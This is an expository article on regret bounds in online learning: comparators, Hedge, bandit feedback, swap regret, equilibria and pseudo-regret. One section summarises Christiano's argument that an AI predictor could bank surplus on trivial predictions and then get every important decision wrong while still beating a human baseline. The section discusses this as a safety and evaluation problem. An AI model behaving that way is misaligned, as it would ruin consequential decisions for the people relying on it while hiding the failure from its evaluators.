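# How the choice of comparator decides what counts as success, in regret bounds and in AI evaluations

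## What a comparator is and how regret uses one

A comparator is the behavior or outcome against which someone measures an agent's result. Investors compare a fund's return with a market index, and drug trials compare a new treatment with an existing one. In AI evaluations the comparator is usually called a baseline, and it may be a human score, a control group or another program. In online learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents that must act while they are still learning, the central measure of performance is regret, which is the comparator's total reward minus the agent's. Zero regret means that the agent did as well as its comparator, and negative regret means that it did better, but how impressive either result is depends on the comparator.

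### The repeated decision problem

In each round, the agent picks one of K options, also called actions, and collects that option's reward. Every option has a reward in each round, usually a number between 0 and 1. Many authors count losses instead, and Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, converts one into the other by setting the reward to 1 minus the loss. With losses, regret is the agent's total loss minus the comparator's.

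Options are often called experts. The term comes from a forecasting version of the problem, in which K advisers each make a prediction, the agent decides whom to follow, and then everyone learns the right answer. The mathematics doesn't require experts to be competent, so an adviser who predicts rain every day counts as one, and so does a single action repeated forever.

The feedback an agent gets after each round affects how it should play and how its regret can be measured. Under full feedback, it sees the rewards of all the options. For example, someone who buys one stock in the morning can look up the price of every other stock that evening. Under bandit feedback, named after the slot machines called "one-armed bandits", the agent sees only the reward of the option it chose. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment never learns what another would have done for that patient. An agent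 in the doctor's position has to try some options that look poor to find out whether they are. The record of play also does not contain the rewards that the comparator would have collected, so anyone evaluating the agent has to estimate its regret or bound it by proof.

The usual comparator is the single option that would have earned the most if the agent had played it in every round. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define regret against it, in slightly different notation, as

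R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ)

where rₜ(a) is the reward of option a in round t, aₜ is the option the agent picked in that round, and both sums run over rounds 1 to T.

An agent is no-regret if its regret per round, R(T)/T, shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) states the same condition as expected regret that grows more slowly than T, where "expected" means averaged over any random choices by the agent and its environment. The name is slightly misleading, because total regret can keep rising forever. If total regret equals the square root of T, it rises from 100 after 10,000 rounds to 1,000 after a million, while regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

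### Four rounds and three comparators

Take two options and an agent that plays B, B, A, A.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A pays | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Option B pays | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays | B | B | A | A | |
| Agent earns | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The best fixed option is A, which earns 3, so the agent's regret against it is 0. The best sequence is A, B, A, A, which earns 4, so the regret against it is 1. Flipping a coin in every round earns 2 on average, so the regret against that is −1. The agent's same four moves match the first comparator, fall short of the second and beat the third. Other comparators fall between the best fixed option and the best sequence, such as those that may switch options a limited number of times or those that swap every use of one option for another.

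The agent's reward of 3 is hard to interpret without a comparator. If both options had paid 1 in every round, an agent choosing blindly would have earned 4. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives this as the reason for measuring regret, since some problems allow higher rewards than others and subtracting the comparator's total corrects for that. Raw reward also fails to separate learning from luck, because an agent that plays A in every round without looking at anything also earns 3 on this table.

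The agent that always plays A has a regret of 0, though, so low regret on one table does not prove learning either. If we swap the two rows, this agent earns 1 while the best fixed option earns 3, so its regret is 2. The agent therefore fails a no-regret guarantee, which has to hold for every table of rewards, including those on which A is a bad choice. The range of tables that a claim of low regret covers matters as much as the size of the regret.

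### How Hedge reaches low regret

The best-known algorithm that meets this demand under full feedback is Hedge, which Slivkins builds up to from an easy case. Suppose one of K forecasters never makes a mistake, and the agent follows the majority of those who have made none so far. Whenever the agent is wrong, at least half of the remaining forecasters were also wrong and drop out. So the agent makes at most log₂ K mistakes, which means at most nine for 1,000 forecasters, however long the game lasts.

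This scheme fails once every forecaster has made a mistake, which tends to happen soon. The weighted majority algorithm therefore keeps forecasters that make mistakes but gives them less weight. Each forecaster starts with a weight of 1, each mistake multiplies that weight by 1 − ε for some small number ε, and the agent follows the weighted vote. Hedge extends this to losses of any size between 0 and 1, multiplying an option's weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of its loss. Instead of taking a vote, it picks an option at random, with probability proportional to the option's weight.

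The agent chooses by lottery because an environment that can predict its choices can force high regret. Suppose there are two options, and in each round the environment assigns a loss of 1 to the one the agent will pick and 0 to the other. After T rounds the agent has lost T. The two options' total losses add up to T, so the better option has lost at most T/2, and the agent's regret is at least T/2.

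Why Hedge works takes only a few lines. The total weight starts at K. In a round where Hedge's expected loss is F, the total shrinks at least by the factor 1 − εF. But it can never fall below the weight of the best option, which is (1 − ε) to the power of L\*, where L\* is that option's total loss. Hedge therefore cannot keep losing unless the best option is losing too. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

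Hedge's expected loss − L\* ≤ (ln K)/ε + 2εL\*

The term (ln K)/ε accounts for regret from starting out ignorant, and it is large when ε is small because the weights then move slowly. The other term accounts for regret from overreacting to chance, and it grows with ε. Slivkins chooses ε to balance the two terms and gets a bound of 2√2 × √(T ln K). With two options, the bound is about 74 over 1,000 rounds, or 0.07 per round, and about 745 over 100,000 rounds, or 0.007 per round. Having 1,000 options over those 100,000 rounds raises it only to about 2,350, because it depends on K through the logarithm. With two options and four rounds, the bound is 4.7, which is more than any agent could lose in four rounds, so it rules out nothing in the small table above.

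Hedge does badly in those four rounds. With ε at 1/2, it plays A with probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/3, and its expected reward is 2, no better than a coin flip. But if the four rounds keep repeating, it earns 2.6 in the second block and 2.88 in the third, and gets closer with each block to the 3 that A earns. Its total regret never passes 1.6, which after 400 rounds is at most 0.004 per round.

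An ε of 1/2 is still too large to be safe in general. If the two options take turns losing 1, Hedge loses 1/2 in the first round of each pair and 2/3 in the second, because it has just shifted weight toward the option about to lose. Either fixed option loses 1 per pair, so Hedge falls another 1/6 behind every two rounds for as long as the game lasts. Longer games therefore need a smaller ε. For two options and 1,000 rounds, the balancing value is about 0.019.

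Under bandit feedback, the agent sees only the loss of the option it picks, so it has to estimate the losses it uses to update the weights. When it picks an option that had probability q, it records the observed loss divided by q, and it records 0 for every other option. An option with a loss of 0.5 and a probability of 1/4 gets an entry of 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages out to 0.5. The agent also occasionally picks an option at random, to keep every probability from getting too close to zero. The estimates are right on average, but their noise weakens the guarantee. Slivkins derives a regret bound that grows like √(KT log K), which with 100 options is about ten times larger than the bound under full feedback.

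### Hannan and Blackwell

The idea is much older than the algorithm. In 1957 James Hannan, a statistician at Michigan State University, published a paper on games that a player repeats many times, knowing the payoffs and seeing the opponent's past moves. The obvious rule is to choose the best reply to the frequencies of those moves, but this is predictable, with the consequences already described. Hannan's strategy plays a smoothed version of the rule (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010, *A Conversation with James Hannan*), and he measured its success by what amounts to regret per round against the best fixed action. Game theorists now call a strategy Hannan consistent if this quantity is at most zero in the long run, which is the no-regret condition.

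In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), David Blackwell studied games whose payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number. The question, as his student Katz puts it in *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, is whether a player can force the average payoff to approach a set chosen in advance, whatever the opponent does. No-regret play is the special case in which the list contains the agent's regret against each option and the set contains every list with no positive entry. Hannan told Gilliland and Ramamoorthi that he had not seen that Blackwell's theory applied to his own problem until Blackwell pointed it out to him.

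Hannan's strategy can be used to choose among forecasters, but few people noticed his paper until computer scientists rediscovered its results in the 1990s. Slivkins credits Hedge to Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) and Freund and Schapire (1997), and *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) also credits Vovk (1990).

### Oblivious and adaptive environments

Everything so far has treated the table of rewards as given. In an oblivious environment that is accurate: the rewards for each action do not depend on the agent's earlier actions, so the whole table could exist before round 1. It may still involve chance. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) allows an oblivious environment to draw its losses at random, provided it does so in advance. In an adaptive environment the rewards may depend on what the agent did before. The weather is oblivious to the forecaster.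 The readers of a news site are not oblivious to the program that selects their articles, since what it shows them can change what they like and drive some of them away. (The literature says "adversary" in both cases, even where nobody means the agent any harm.)

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that the distinction matters only for agents that randomize. If an agent is deterministic, anyone who knows its rule can work out its moves in advance and write a table that does as much damage as an opponent who watches and reacts.

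Hedge's bound holds in both oblivious and adaptive environments, but its comparator means something different in each. In an oblivious environment, the row for option A shows the rewards an agent would have received by playing A throughout. In an adaptive one, it shows the rewards A offered while the agent played B, B, A, A. An agent that always played A might have met different rewards from round 2 onward, so its total might not have been 3. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the interpretation of regret ambiguous in this case. Policy regret removes the ambiguity by using the total the comparator would have received once the environment had reacted to its choices, but calculating that total requires knowing how the environment would have reacted.

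The formula for R(T) contains three more decisions of this sort. First, it compares the agent only with fixed options. Second, it selects the best option after the fact, using the rewards that actually occurred, whereas pseudo-regret uses the option with the best average, selected beforehand. Third, it scores the comparator in the rounds that the agent went through. When behavior determines what comes next, as in driving, a skilled expert might never have got into those situations.

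## Choosing the set of alternatives

An agent can match the best fixed action and still play badly. Suppose option A pays 1 and option B pays 0 in each of 5,000 rounds, and then the payoffs swap for another 5,000. Choosing the same option throughout earns 5,000 in total. Hedge, the weight-based algorithm described above, soon settles on A and keeps favoring it until the end, because the weights become equal again only after A has lost as many rounds as B did. Hedge earns about 4,999.5, so its regret is about half a point. Switching from A to B after round 5,000 would have earned 10,000.

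Hedge's result is therefore excellent or terrible depending on whether "A, then B" is among the alternatives. Adding alternatives to a comparison set can raise the best total but never lower it, so low regret against a larger set is both more valuable and harder to achieve.

### What a larger set costs

An expert in Hedge can be a whole plan, such as "A for 5,000 rounds, then B", rather than just a single action. The regret bound given earlier then becomes a constant times √(T ln N), where N is the number of plans. Orabona (2019) proves this in *Online Learning* with a smaller constant, √2, which gives a bound of 215 for 10 fixed actions over 10,000 rounds. The table omits the constant and applies the formula to five comparison sets, where K is the number of actions and S is the number of stretches between switches.

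| What the agent is compared with | Number of alternatives (N) | Growth rate | √(T ln N) for 10 actions, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best fixed action | 10 | √(T ln K) | 152 |
| Its own play with one action replaced by another | 90 | √(T ln K) | 212 |
| Its own play under any swap rule | 10 billion | √(KT ln K) | 480 |
| The best sequence with up to 9 switches (S = 10) | about 10⁴⁰ | √(ST ln(KT/S)) | 960 |
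| The best sequence of any kind | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | T | 15,174 |

These growth rates, which ignore constants, match the proven rates for algorithms designed for each set. *Sparsity-Based Interpolation of External, Internal and Swap Regret* (Lu, Sun and Zhang, 2025) lists the rates for fixed actions and for the two kinds of replacement, and notes that no algorithm can improve on the rate for swap rules when T is much larger than K. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (Lu and Zhang, 2019) says the same of the rate for limited switching. Going from 10 alternatives to 10 billion only triples the bound. The bound in the last row, 15,174, guarantees nothing, since no agent could lose that much in 10,000 rounds.

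### Sequences of actions

Regret against the best fixed action is called static or external regret. Regret against sequences of actions with a limited number of switches is called switching or tracking regret, and regret against arbitrary sequences is called dynamic regret.

No computer can store 10⁴⁰ weights, one for each sequence with up to nine switches. Herbster and Warmuth found in 1998 that one weight per action is enough, as long as no weight gets too small. In their fixed share algorithm, every action gives a small part of its weight to the others after each round. Lu and Zhang get the same effect by keeping every action's probability at or above S/(TK), which is 0.0001 in the example with A and B. With the learning rate Lu and Zhang recommend, B is back to even odds a little over 200 rounds after the change, compared with 5,000 for Hedge.

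The bound gets weaker as the comparator switches more often. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 960 for a comparator with 10 stretches and about 2,600 for one with 100. It exceeds 10,000 beyond roughly 2,800 stretches, or a switch every three or four rounds.

If the comparator can switch actions without limit, low regret is impossible in general. Suppose that in each round, one of 10 actions, chosen at random, gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. Over 10,000 rounds, any agent gets a total reward of 1,000 on average. The best fixed action in hindsight gets about 1,050, so a regret of about 50 is normal. The best sequence of actions includes the rewarded action in every round and gets 10,000, so every agent has a regret of about 9,000. There is nothing to learn in this environment, so that regret measures only the comparator's advantage from knowing the random outcomes.

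Researchers who want to use dynamic regret therefore restrict the environment or let the bound depend on the comparator, as *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) explains. When actions are points in space, such as thermostat settings, a common measure of how much the comparator changes is its path length P, the total distance it moves. According to *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021), no algorithm can guarantee a rate better than √(T(1 + P)). Orabona presents an algorithm that achieves this rate, up to a small extra term, without knowing P in advance. It runs several copies of a simple learner, each with a different learning rate, and combines them with a version of Hedge. On a scale from 0 to 1, a comparator that drifts by 0.001 per round moves a total of 10 in 10,000 rounds, and the rate is about 330. If the comparator jumps from one end to the other every round,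 its path length is nearly 10,000 and the rate is about 10,000, or 1 per round, which makes the guarantee worthless.

### Swap rules

Another way to enlarge the set is to build alternatives from the agent's own play. A swap rule has the form "whenever you played A, play B instead". The agent below plays A in odd rounds and B in even rounds, for 10,000 rounds.

| | Odd rounds | Even rounds | Total |
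|---|---|---|---|
| Option A pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option B pays | 0 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Option C pays | 1 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Agent plays | A | B | |
| Agent earns | 0 | 1 | 5,000 |

The agent spends half its time on an option that never pays anything. Its regret against fixed actions is still zero, because B and C also earn 5,000. But under the rule "whenever you played A, play C", it would have earned 10,000, so its regret against that rule is 5,000. (An example like this needs at least three actions. With two, low regret against fixed actions guarantees low regret against swap rules as well.)

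Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, put these notions into one framework, in which a comparison set is a set of functions that map the action the agent took to the action it might have taken. If the set contains only constant functions, which send every action to the same one, the result is external regret. Internal regret allows functions that replace one action and leave the rest alone, and swap regret allows every function, so it can replace A with C and B with D at the same time. In symbols, swap regret is

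max_φ Σₜ rₜ(φ(aₜ)) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ)

where φ ranges over all K^K functions from actions to actions.

Internal regret can be misleading when there are many actions. An agent that picks at random among a million actions plays each one so rarely that replacing any single action could gain it at most a millionth of a point per round, however badly it plays. Swap regret avoids this problem because a rule can replace all million actions at once.

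*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) illustrates swaps with weather forecasts. If it rained on half of the days for which a forecaster announced a 30% chance of rain, the forecaster should regret not having said 50% on those days. A forecaster with no regrets of this kind is calibrated, meaning it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast probability.

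An agent can't just give the swap rules to Hedge as experts, because the reward from following a rule depends on what the agent plays. The standard solution, which Lu and colleagues describe, is to keep weights on the rules, average the rules into one, and play a lottery that the averaged rule leaves unchanged. Suppose the averaged rule turns half of all A's into C's and a quarter of all C's into A's. If the agent plays C twice as often as A, the rule swaps equal numbers in each direction, so the probabilities of A and C stay the same. The agent therefore earns what it would have earned by following the averaged rule, and its swap regret equals the ordinary regret of the weights. In 2007 Blum and Mansour showed how to get the same guarantee without storing K^K weights.

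### Equilibria and manipulation

When several learning agents play a game against each other, the comparison set also determines which kind of equilibrium their play approaches. Game theorists define these equilibria using a mediator, who draws a combination of actions from a distribution known to everyone and privately recommends to each player their action. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by ignoring the mediator and always playing some fixed action. It is a correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by deviating, even after hearing the recommendation.

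Players with no external regret approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and players with no swap regret approach the set of correlated equilibria. In both cases it is the overall frequencies of their joint actions that do so, and the players themselves may keep changing what they do forever. The reason is almost a matter of definition. If the record of past play serves as the mediator's distribution, then "no fixed action would have earned me more" is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium, and "no swap rule would have earned me more" is the condition for a correlated one. (Players with no policy regret reach a larger set, the policy equilibria that Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, introduced.)

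*From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference by what a player can infer from a recommendation. Suppose the odd and even columns in the example above are two moves of an opponent whose payoff is always the same. The agent's play then forms a coarse correlated equilibrium, since no fixed action beats it. But a player who is told "A" can infer that the opponent is making the odd-round move and that C will pay 1, so the same play is not a correlated equilibrium.

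Peng and Rubinstein report that opponents can manipulate many of the simple algorithms that guarantee only low external regret, but cannot manipulate agents with the stronger guarantee of no swap regret. Against such an agent, an opponent cannot in the long run earn more than it would by announcing its strategy in advance and sticking to it. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) notes that sellers with vanishing external regret can still end up with collusive prices, and that low swap regret can help prevent this.

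### The price of low swap regret

For a long time, achieving low swap regret looked impractical in games with many actions. With K actions, reducing external regret to ε per round takes about ln K/ε² rounds, while the best swap-regret algorithms needed about K ln K/ε². In poker, where an action is a complete plan for every hand and every bet, K is enormous.

In 2023, Dagan and colleagues and, independently, Peng and Rubinstein removed most of the dependence on K with very similar algorithms. The algorithm of Dagan and colleagues runs copies of an ordinary no-regret algorithm on several time scales and averages their choices. If the ordinary algorithm reaches external regret ε in M rounds, the combination with d time scales reaches swap regret ε + 1/d in M^d rounds.

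The new method needs far fewer rounds when K is large and the target is lenient. With a trillion actions and a target of 0.5 per round, the older method needs about 10¹⁴ rounds and the new one about a billion, ignoring constants. With only 10 actions, the older method needs about 90 rounds and the new one more than half a million. Tightening the target to 0.1 with a trillion actions raises the new method's requirement to about 10⁶⁰ rounds, far more than the older one needs. Both groups proved that no method can avoid this trade-off, because the number of rounds must grow either roughly in proportion to K or exponentially as the target shrinks. The new algorithms also require that the agent be scored by the average reward of its lottery. If it has to commit to a single action in each round, it still needs about K/ε² rounds.

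Anagnostides and colleagues proved that games like poker do not escape the trade-off, even though their many strategies are built from a much smaller number of decisions. In games with sequential moves, an agent needs exponentially many rounds to make its swap regret small relative to the size of the game, even with unlimited computing power and an oblivious environment. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) extends this result to problems in which an action combines many parts. In those problems, no algorithm can hold swap regret to a rate T^p with p below 1 until the number of rounds, T, is exponentially large.

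Some kinds of structure do help. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) shows that when each action is a single number and the losses are convex, swap regret can be held to about √T even with infinitely many actions. Convex here means that the average of two actions never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. The previous best rate was T^(2/3), which is about 464 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for √T.

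Another option is to allow the agent more regret against complicated rules. Lu and colleagues designed one algorithm whose regret against each rule depends on how much the rule changes the agent's actions. Ignoring logarithms, the bound against a rule that replaces one action out of 10 is about √T, or 100 after 10,000 rounds. Against a rule that replaces all 10, no two with the same action, it is about 316. *Comparator-Adaptive Φ-Regret* (2025) gives simpler algorithms with better bounds. Users of such algorithms don't have to choose between internal and swap regret in advance.

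### Christiano's surplus argument

These measures all add up rewards across rounds, so an agent can make up for failure in one round with success in another. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, a post on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a natural definition of predicting well is therefore too weak to make an AI system safe to rely on. Under that definition, the system's predictions are, in total, as good as those of the best strategy any living human could carry out.

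Suppose the system makes 10,000 predictions, of which 9,900 concern trivial details that look random to people and 100 concern important decisions. The best human strategy gets half of the trivial predictions right by guessing, and 90 of the important ones, for a total of 5,040. A system that finds a faint pattern in the details and gets 51% of them right scores 5,049 on those alone. It can then get all 100 important predictions wrong and still beat the best human strategy. In Christiano's terms, the system earns a "point" whenever it predicts a detail that humans can't, and spends one each time it ruins a decision.

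He considers such behavior very unnatural, and to exclude it he asks for a guarantee that the system will do as well as every simple modification of itself. The comparison class might contain, for example, every strategy that people could carry out if they could consult the system. One such strategy, accepting the system's answers on the details and using human judgment for the important decisions, scores 5,139. Against this comparator, the system that looked slightly better than human has a regret of 90. Swap regret likewise compares what the agent did with edited versions of it.

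Christiano calls this "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least". He doesn't say why, but it has some clear drawbacks. "Simple" has no precise meaning here, and a fault shows up only if the class contains a modification that would expose it. Each system is also measured against a different standard, so a poor system with no easy improvements can pass while a better one fails. Regret also grows with the size of the class. Christiano says it scales with the logarithm of that size under full feedback, as in prediction, but with up to the full size when the agent has to try each strategy.

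A no-regret guarantee always allows some regret, including with the larger class. Even with only two strategies in the class, Orabona's bound over 10,000 rounds is 118, so a system could lose all 90 points on the important questions and stay within it. To rule that out, someone would have to know in advance which questions are important and give them more weight or score them separately.

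## Best in hindsight or best on average

The "best" of a fixed set of alternatives can mean the one that turned out best or the one that had the best expected reward. Suppose an agent bets on a fair coin, earns 1 for each correct call, and always calls heads. It averages 1/2 per toss. The hindsight comparator, the call that turned out best on each toss, earns 1 every time, so the agent falls short of it by an average of 1/2 per toss. The expected comparator is the call with the best average reward before the toss. Heads and tails both average 1/2, so the agent matches this comparator.

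### Where the maximum stands

Let G(a) be the total reward of option a over T rounds and G the agent's total. E stands for the average over everything that depends on chance, including the agent's own lotteries. The two measures are

expected regret = E[maxₐ G(a)] − E[G]

pseudo-regret = maxₐ E[G(a)] − E[G]

Expected regret compares the learner with the best option in each possible run of the game, then averages the difference over runs. Pseudo-regret compares the learner with the single option that has the best average total across all runs. The names are confusing because pseudo-regret is the one whose comparator is chosen by expected performance.

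Pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret. For any option b, maxₐ G(a) is at least G(b) in every run, so E[maxₐ G(a)] ≥ E[G(b)]. This holds for the option with the best average, so E[maxₐ G(a)] ≥ maxₐ E[G(a)]. Subtracting E[G] from both sides leaves expected regret on the left and pseudo-regret on the right.

The agent's total cancels out of the difference between the two measures. In an oblivious environment, the agent's choices don't affect the totals G(a) either, so the difference is the same for every agent. In such an environment, switching measures can't change which of two agents ranks higher, but it can change whether an agent seems to have failed.

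### Ten fair coins

Suppose ten options each pay 0 or 1 with equal chance in each of 10,000 rounds. Every agent earns 5,000 on average however it chooses, and so does every fixed option, so every agent has a pseudo-regret of 0.

The luckiest option earns more than 5,000. Each option's total has a standard deviation of 50, and the largest of ten such totals is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so every agent has an expected regret of about 77. Seldin gives the formula √(T ln K / 2) for this regret, which is accurate when T and K are both large but gives 107 for ten options.

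| Number of coins (K) | Average lead of the luckiest after 10,000 rounds | √(T ln K / 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 59 |
| 10 | 77 | 107 |
| 100 | 125 | 152 |
| 1,000 | 162 | 186 |

Seldin's explanation is that the hindsight competitor gets K tries at the 10,000 tosses and keeps the best one, while the agent gets a single try. An evaluator who adds 990 more coins to the original ten doubles every agent's expected regret, although no agent has got any worse. Seldin compares this kind of selection to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. The more poor archers take part, the more likely it is that one of them wins the place with a lucky shot. (A human baseline that takes the best person separately on each task has the same advantage, and so does the best of many submissions to a leaderboard.)

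The coins also give a lower bound on any algorithm's worst-case regret. Every algorithm has an average regret of 77 over all the tables that ten coins can produce, so it must have a regret of at least 77 on at least one of them. For large K and T, a refined analysis of Hedge gives an upper bound that matches the formula, so no algorithm can improve on Hedge's worst case.

### Logarithms and square roots

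In a stochastic problem, where each option's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, pseudo-regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. The algorithm UCB1 ("upper confidence bound") achieves this under bandit feedback. For each option, it adds a bonus of √(3 ln t / 2n) to the average reward so far, where t is the current round and n is the number of times the agent has played the option. It then plays the option with the highest sum. An option can therefore have the highest sum because its average reward is high or because the agent has rarely played it.

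Suppose an option's average reward is Δ lower than the best option's. After about 6 ln T/Δ² plays, its bonus is so small that the agent will almost never choose it again. Each of those plays yields Δ less than the best option on average, so the option adds about 6 ln T/Δ to the pseudo-regret.

With two options and a gap of 0.1, Seldin's bound for UCB1 is 553 over 10,000 rounds and 1,106 over 100 million. Exp3, the version of Hedge for bandit feedback, has a bound of √(2KT ln K), which is 167 over 10,000 rounds and 16,651 over 100 million. UCB1 has the worse guarantee in the shorter game and a far better one in the longer game, but its guarantee depends on the rewards being independent draws. Stochastic problems are easier still under full feedback. An agent that always plays the option with the best record so far then has a pseudo-regret that stops growing, though it could do very badly in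 an environment that can predict its choices.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain that no one can hope to prove a bound on expected regret below order √T in general, because total rewards typically fluctuate by that amount. In *First-order regret bounds for combinatorial semi-bandits*, Neu (2015) points out that an algorithm with zero pseudo-regret can still have an expected regret of order √T when several options tie for best, as the coins do. He calls comparisons between the two kinds of bound "rather misleading". On the ten coins, an algorithm with a logarithmic bound on pseudo-regret and one with a square-root bound on expected regret both have an expected regret of 77, even though the first may look much better.

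Expected regret and pseudo-regret nearly agree when one option is clearly best. Suppose one coin pays 60% of the time and another pays 50%. After 10,000 rounds the better coin leads by 1,000 on average, which is 14 standard deviations, so it is practically certain to be the best coin in hindsight too. If the chances are 51% and 50%, the worse coin finishes ahead in about 8% of runs, and expected regret exceeds pseudo-regret by about 2.5. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that when a single option is best, the difference never exceeds a constant times ln K/Δ, however long the game lasts.

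### Environments that react

In an oblivious environment, a pseudo-regret guarantee that holds for every table of rewards is also a guarantee on expected regret. The totals G(a) are fixed for any one table, so the best option in hindsight is also the best on average. If the environment draws its table at random, the guarantee applies to each table it might draw, and so to the average over them. This argument doesn't apply to UCB1's logarithmic bound, which holds only on average over the random tables.

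This reasoning fails in an adaptive environment, where the agent's own lotteries help to determine the table. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, show how much the two measures can then differ. They start with a stochastic problem in which option 1 always pays 1/2, and option 2 pays 1 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise. An agent with very low pseudo-regret can't try option 2 often. If we divide the game into stretches, each three times as long as the one before, there must be a stretch in which the agent hardly tries option 2.

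In that stretch the environment raises option 2's chance of giving a reward to 5/8. If the agent doesn't notice, the chance stays there, and option 2 soon makes up for its earlier losses and pulls ahead. If the agent starts to play option 2 more often, the environment lowers the chance to 3/8 again, so the agent can't benefit from the change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent misses the change in 10% of runs. Option 2 finishes 1,000 points ahead of the agent in those runs and 1,000 points behind it in the rest, while option 1 always finishes about level with it. The hindsight comparator is option 2 in the runs where the agent missed the change and option 1 in the others, so expected regret is about 100 points. The expected comparator has to be the same option in every run. It is option 1, because option 2 finishes 800 points behind the agent on average, so the pseudo-regret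 is about 0.

Auer and Chiang prove that if an agent's pseudo-regret in stochastic problems grows more slowly than (ln T)^β for some β < 2, its expected regret must grow almost in proportion to T against some adaptive environment. They also construct an algorithm with a pseudo-regret of order ln T in stochastic problems and √(T ln T) in adaptive environments. This algorithm is close to optimal in pseudo-regret but, by the first result, has almost no guarantee on its expected regret in adaptive environments.

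### The equilibrium caveat

When two learning agents play a game against each other, each is an adaptive environment for the other. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player gains what the other loses, if both players have low regret, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) describes this result as well known.

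The argument rests on the sum of the two players' regrets. Each player's regret per round is what the best reply to the opponent's average play would have earned, minus what the player earned. Since one player's earnings are the other's losses, the actual earnings cancel in the sum. The sum is therefore the total the players could gain by replying optimally to each other's average play, which is zero only at an equilibrium.

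The best reply here must be chosen separately for each run, against the play in that run. Pseudo-regret allows only one reply for all runs. Roux, Wirth and colleagues (2021) show in *Efficient Online-Bandit Strategies for Minimax Learning Problems* that the sum of the players' pseudo-regrets can therefore be smaller than the amount they could still gain on average, so a small sum doesn't show that they are near an equilibrium. That conclusion does follow with expected regret, because the sum is then an upper limit on the average gain.

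The failure is easy to see in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player tosses a coin before the first round and then shows that side forever. Averaged over runs, each player wins half the rounds and would have done no better by always showing heads or always showing tails, so both have a pseudo-regret of 0. But in any single run, one player loses every round and could have won every round by showing the other side. At equilibrium, both players would show each side half the time.

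No sensible algorithm plays like this, because one that did would have high pseudo-regret against an opponent who always shows heads. The example proves only that zero pseudo-regret in a match doesn't make the play an equilibrium.

The strongest guarantees limit the regret of the actual run with high probability. According to Slivkins, Hedge has such a guarantee under full feedback, and so does a version of Exp3 under bandit feedback. With ordinary Exp3, a single unlikely choice can produce an enormous loss estimate and disrupt the whole run. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi present a more stable variant, Exp3.P, which adds a bonus to each option's estimated reward, with larger bonuses for options it rarely picks. With 10 options and 10,000 rounds, the bound on Exp3's pseudo-regret is 679, while the bound on Exp3.P's regret, which holds with 99% probability, is 4,280.

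*Bandit Linear Optimization for Sequential Decision Making and Extensive-Form Games* (2021) warns that players without a high-probability guarantee may not reach zero average regret when they play each other. Its own method lacks this guarantee, because its regret bound holds only in expectation. A bound "in expectation" can refer to either measure, so anyone drawing conclusions about equilibria from such a bound has to check whether the maximum is taken inside or outside the expectation.

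### Choosing a standard

The expected comparator is the better choice when luck should not count and there is good reason to trust a probability model. If a hospital assigns treatments to similar patients at random, doctors want to know which treatment has the highest expected cure rate, because one that did best by luck may not be the best for the next patient.

The hindsight comparator is the better choice when no one trusts a probability model. Seldin's example is spam filtering, where spammers change their messages to get past the filter, so past averages are a poor guide to future ones. Hindsight regret can be calculated from the record of rewards alone, provided the record covers the options that the agent did not choose. But some of the regret may be due to luck. For example, a regret of 80 against ten options over 10,000 rounds is about what chance would produce if every option were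 a fair coin.

Hu and colleagues use both measures in analyzing COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm that combines Hedge with a safe strategy chosen by the user. The algorithm mostly follows the safe strategy at first, and gives Hedge more weight only after some alternative has clearly outperformed that strategy. It decides when to do this using regret in hindsight, which it can calculate from the rewards so far. But the main guarantees are for pseudo-regret, so the proof needs a limit on the difference between the two. For adaptive environments, Hu and colleagues get this limit by assuming that the agent's past play can shift the average losses by at most about √T in total.

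Ignoring logarithmic factors, the pseudo-regret of COMPASS-Hedge is then at most of order √T, and at most of order 1/Δ in a stochastic problem with a single best option. Its regret against the safe strategy hardly grows with T in any environment.

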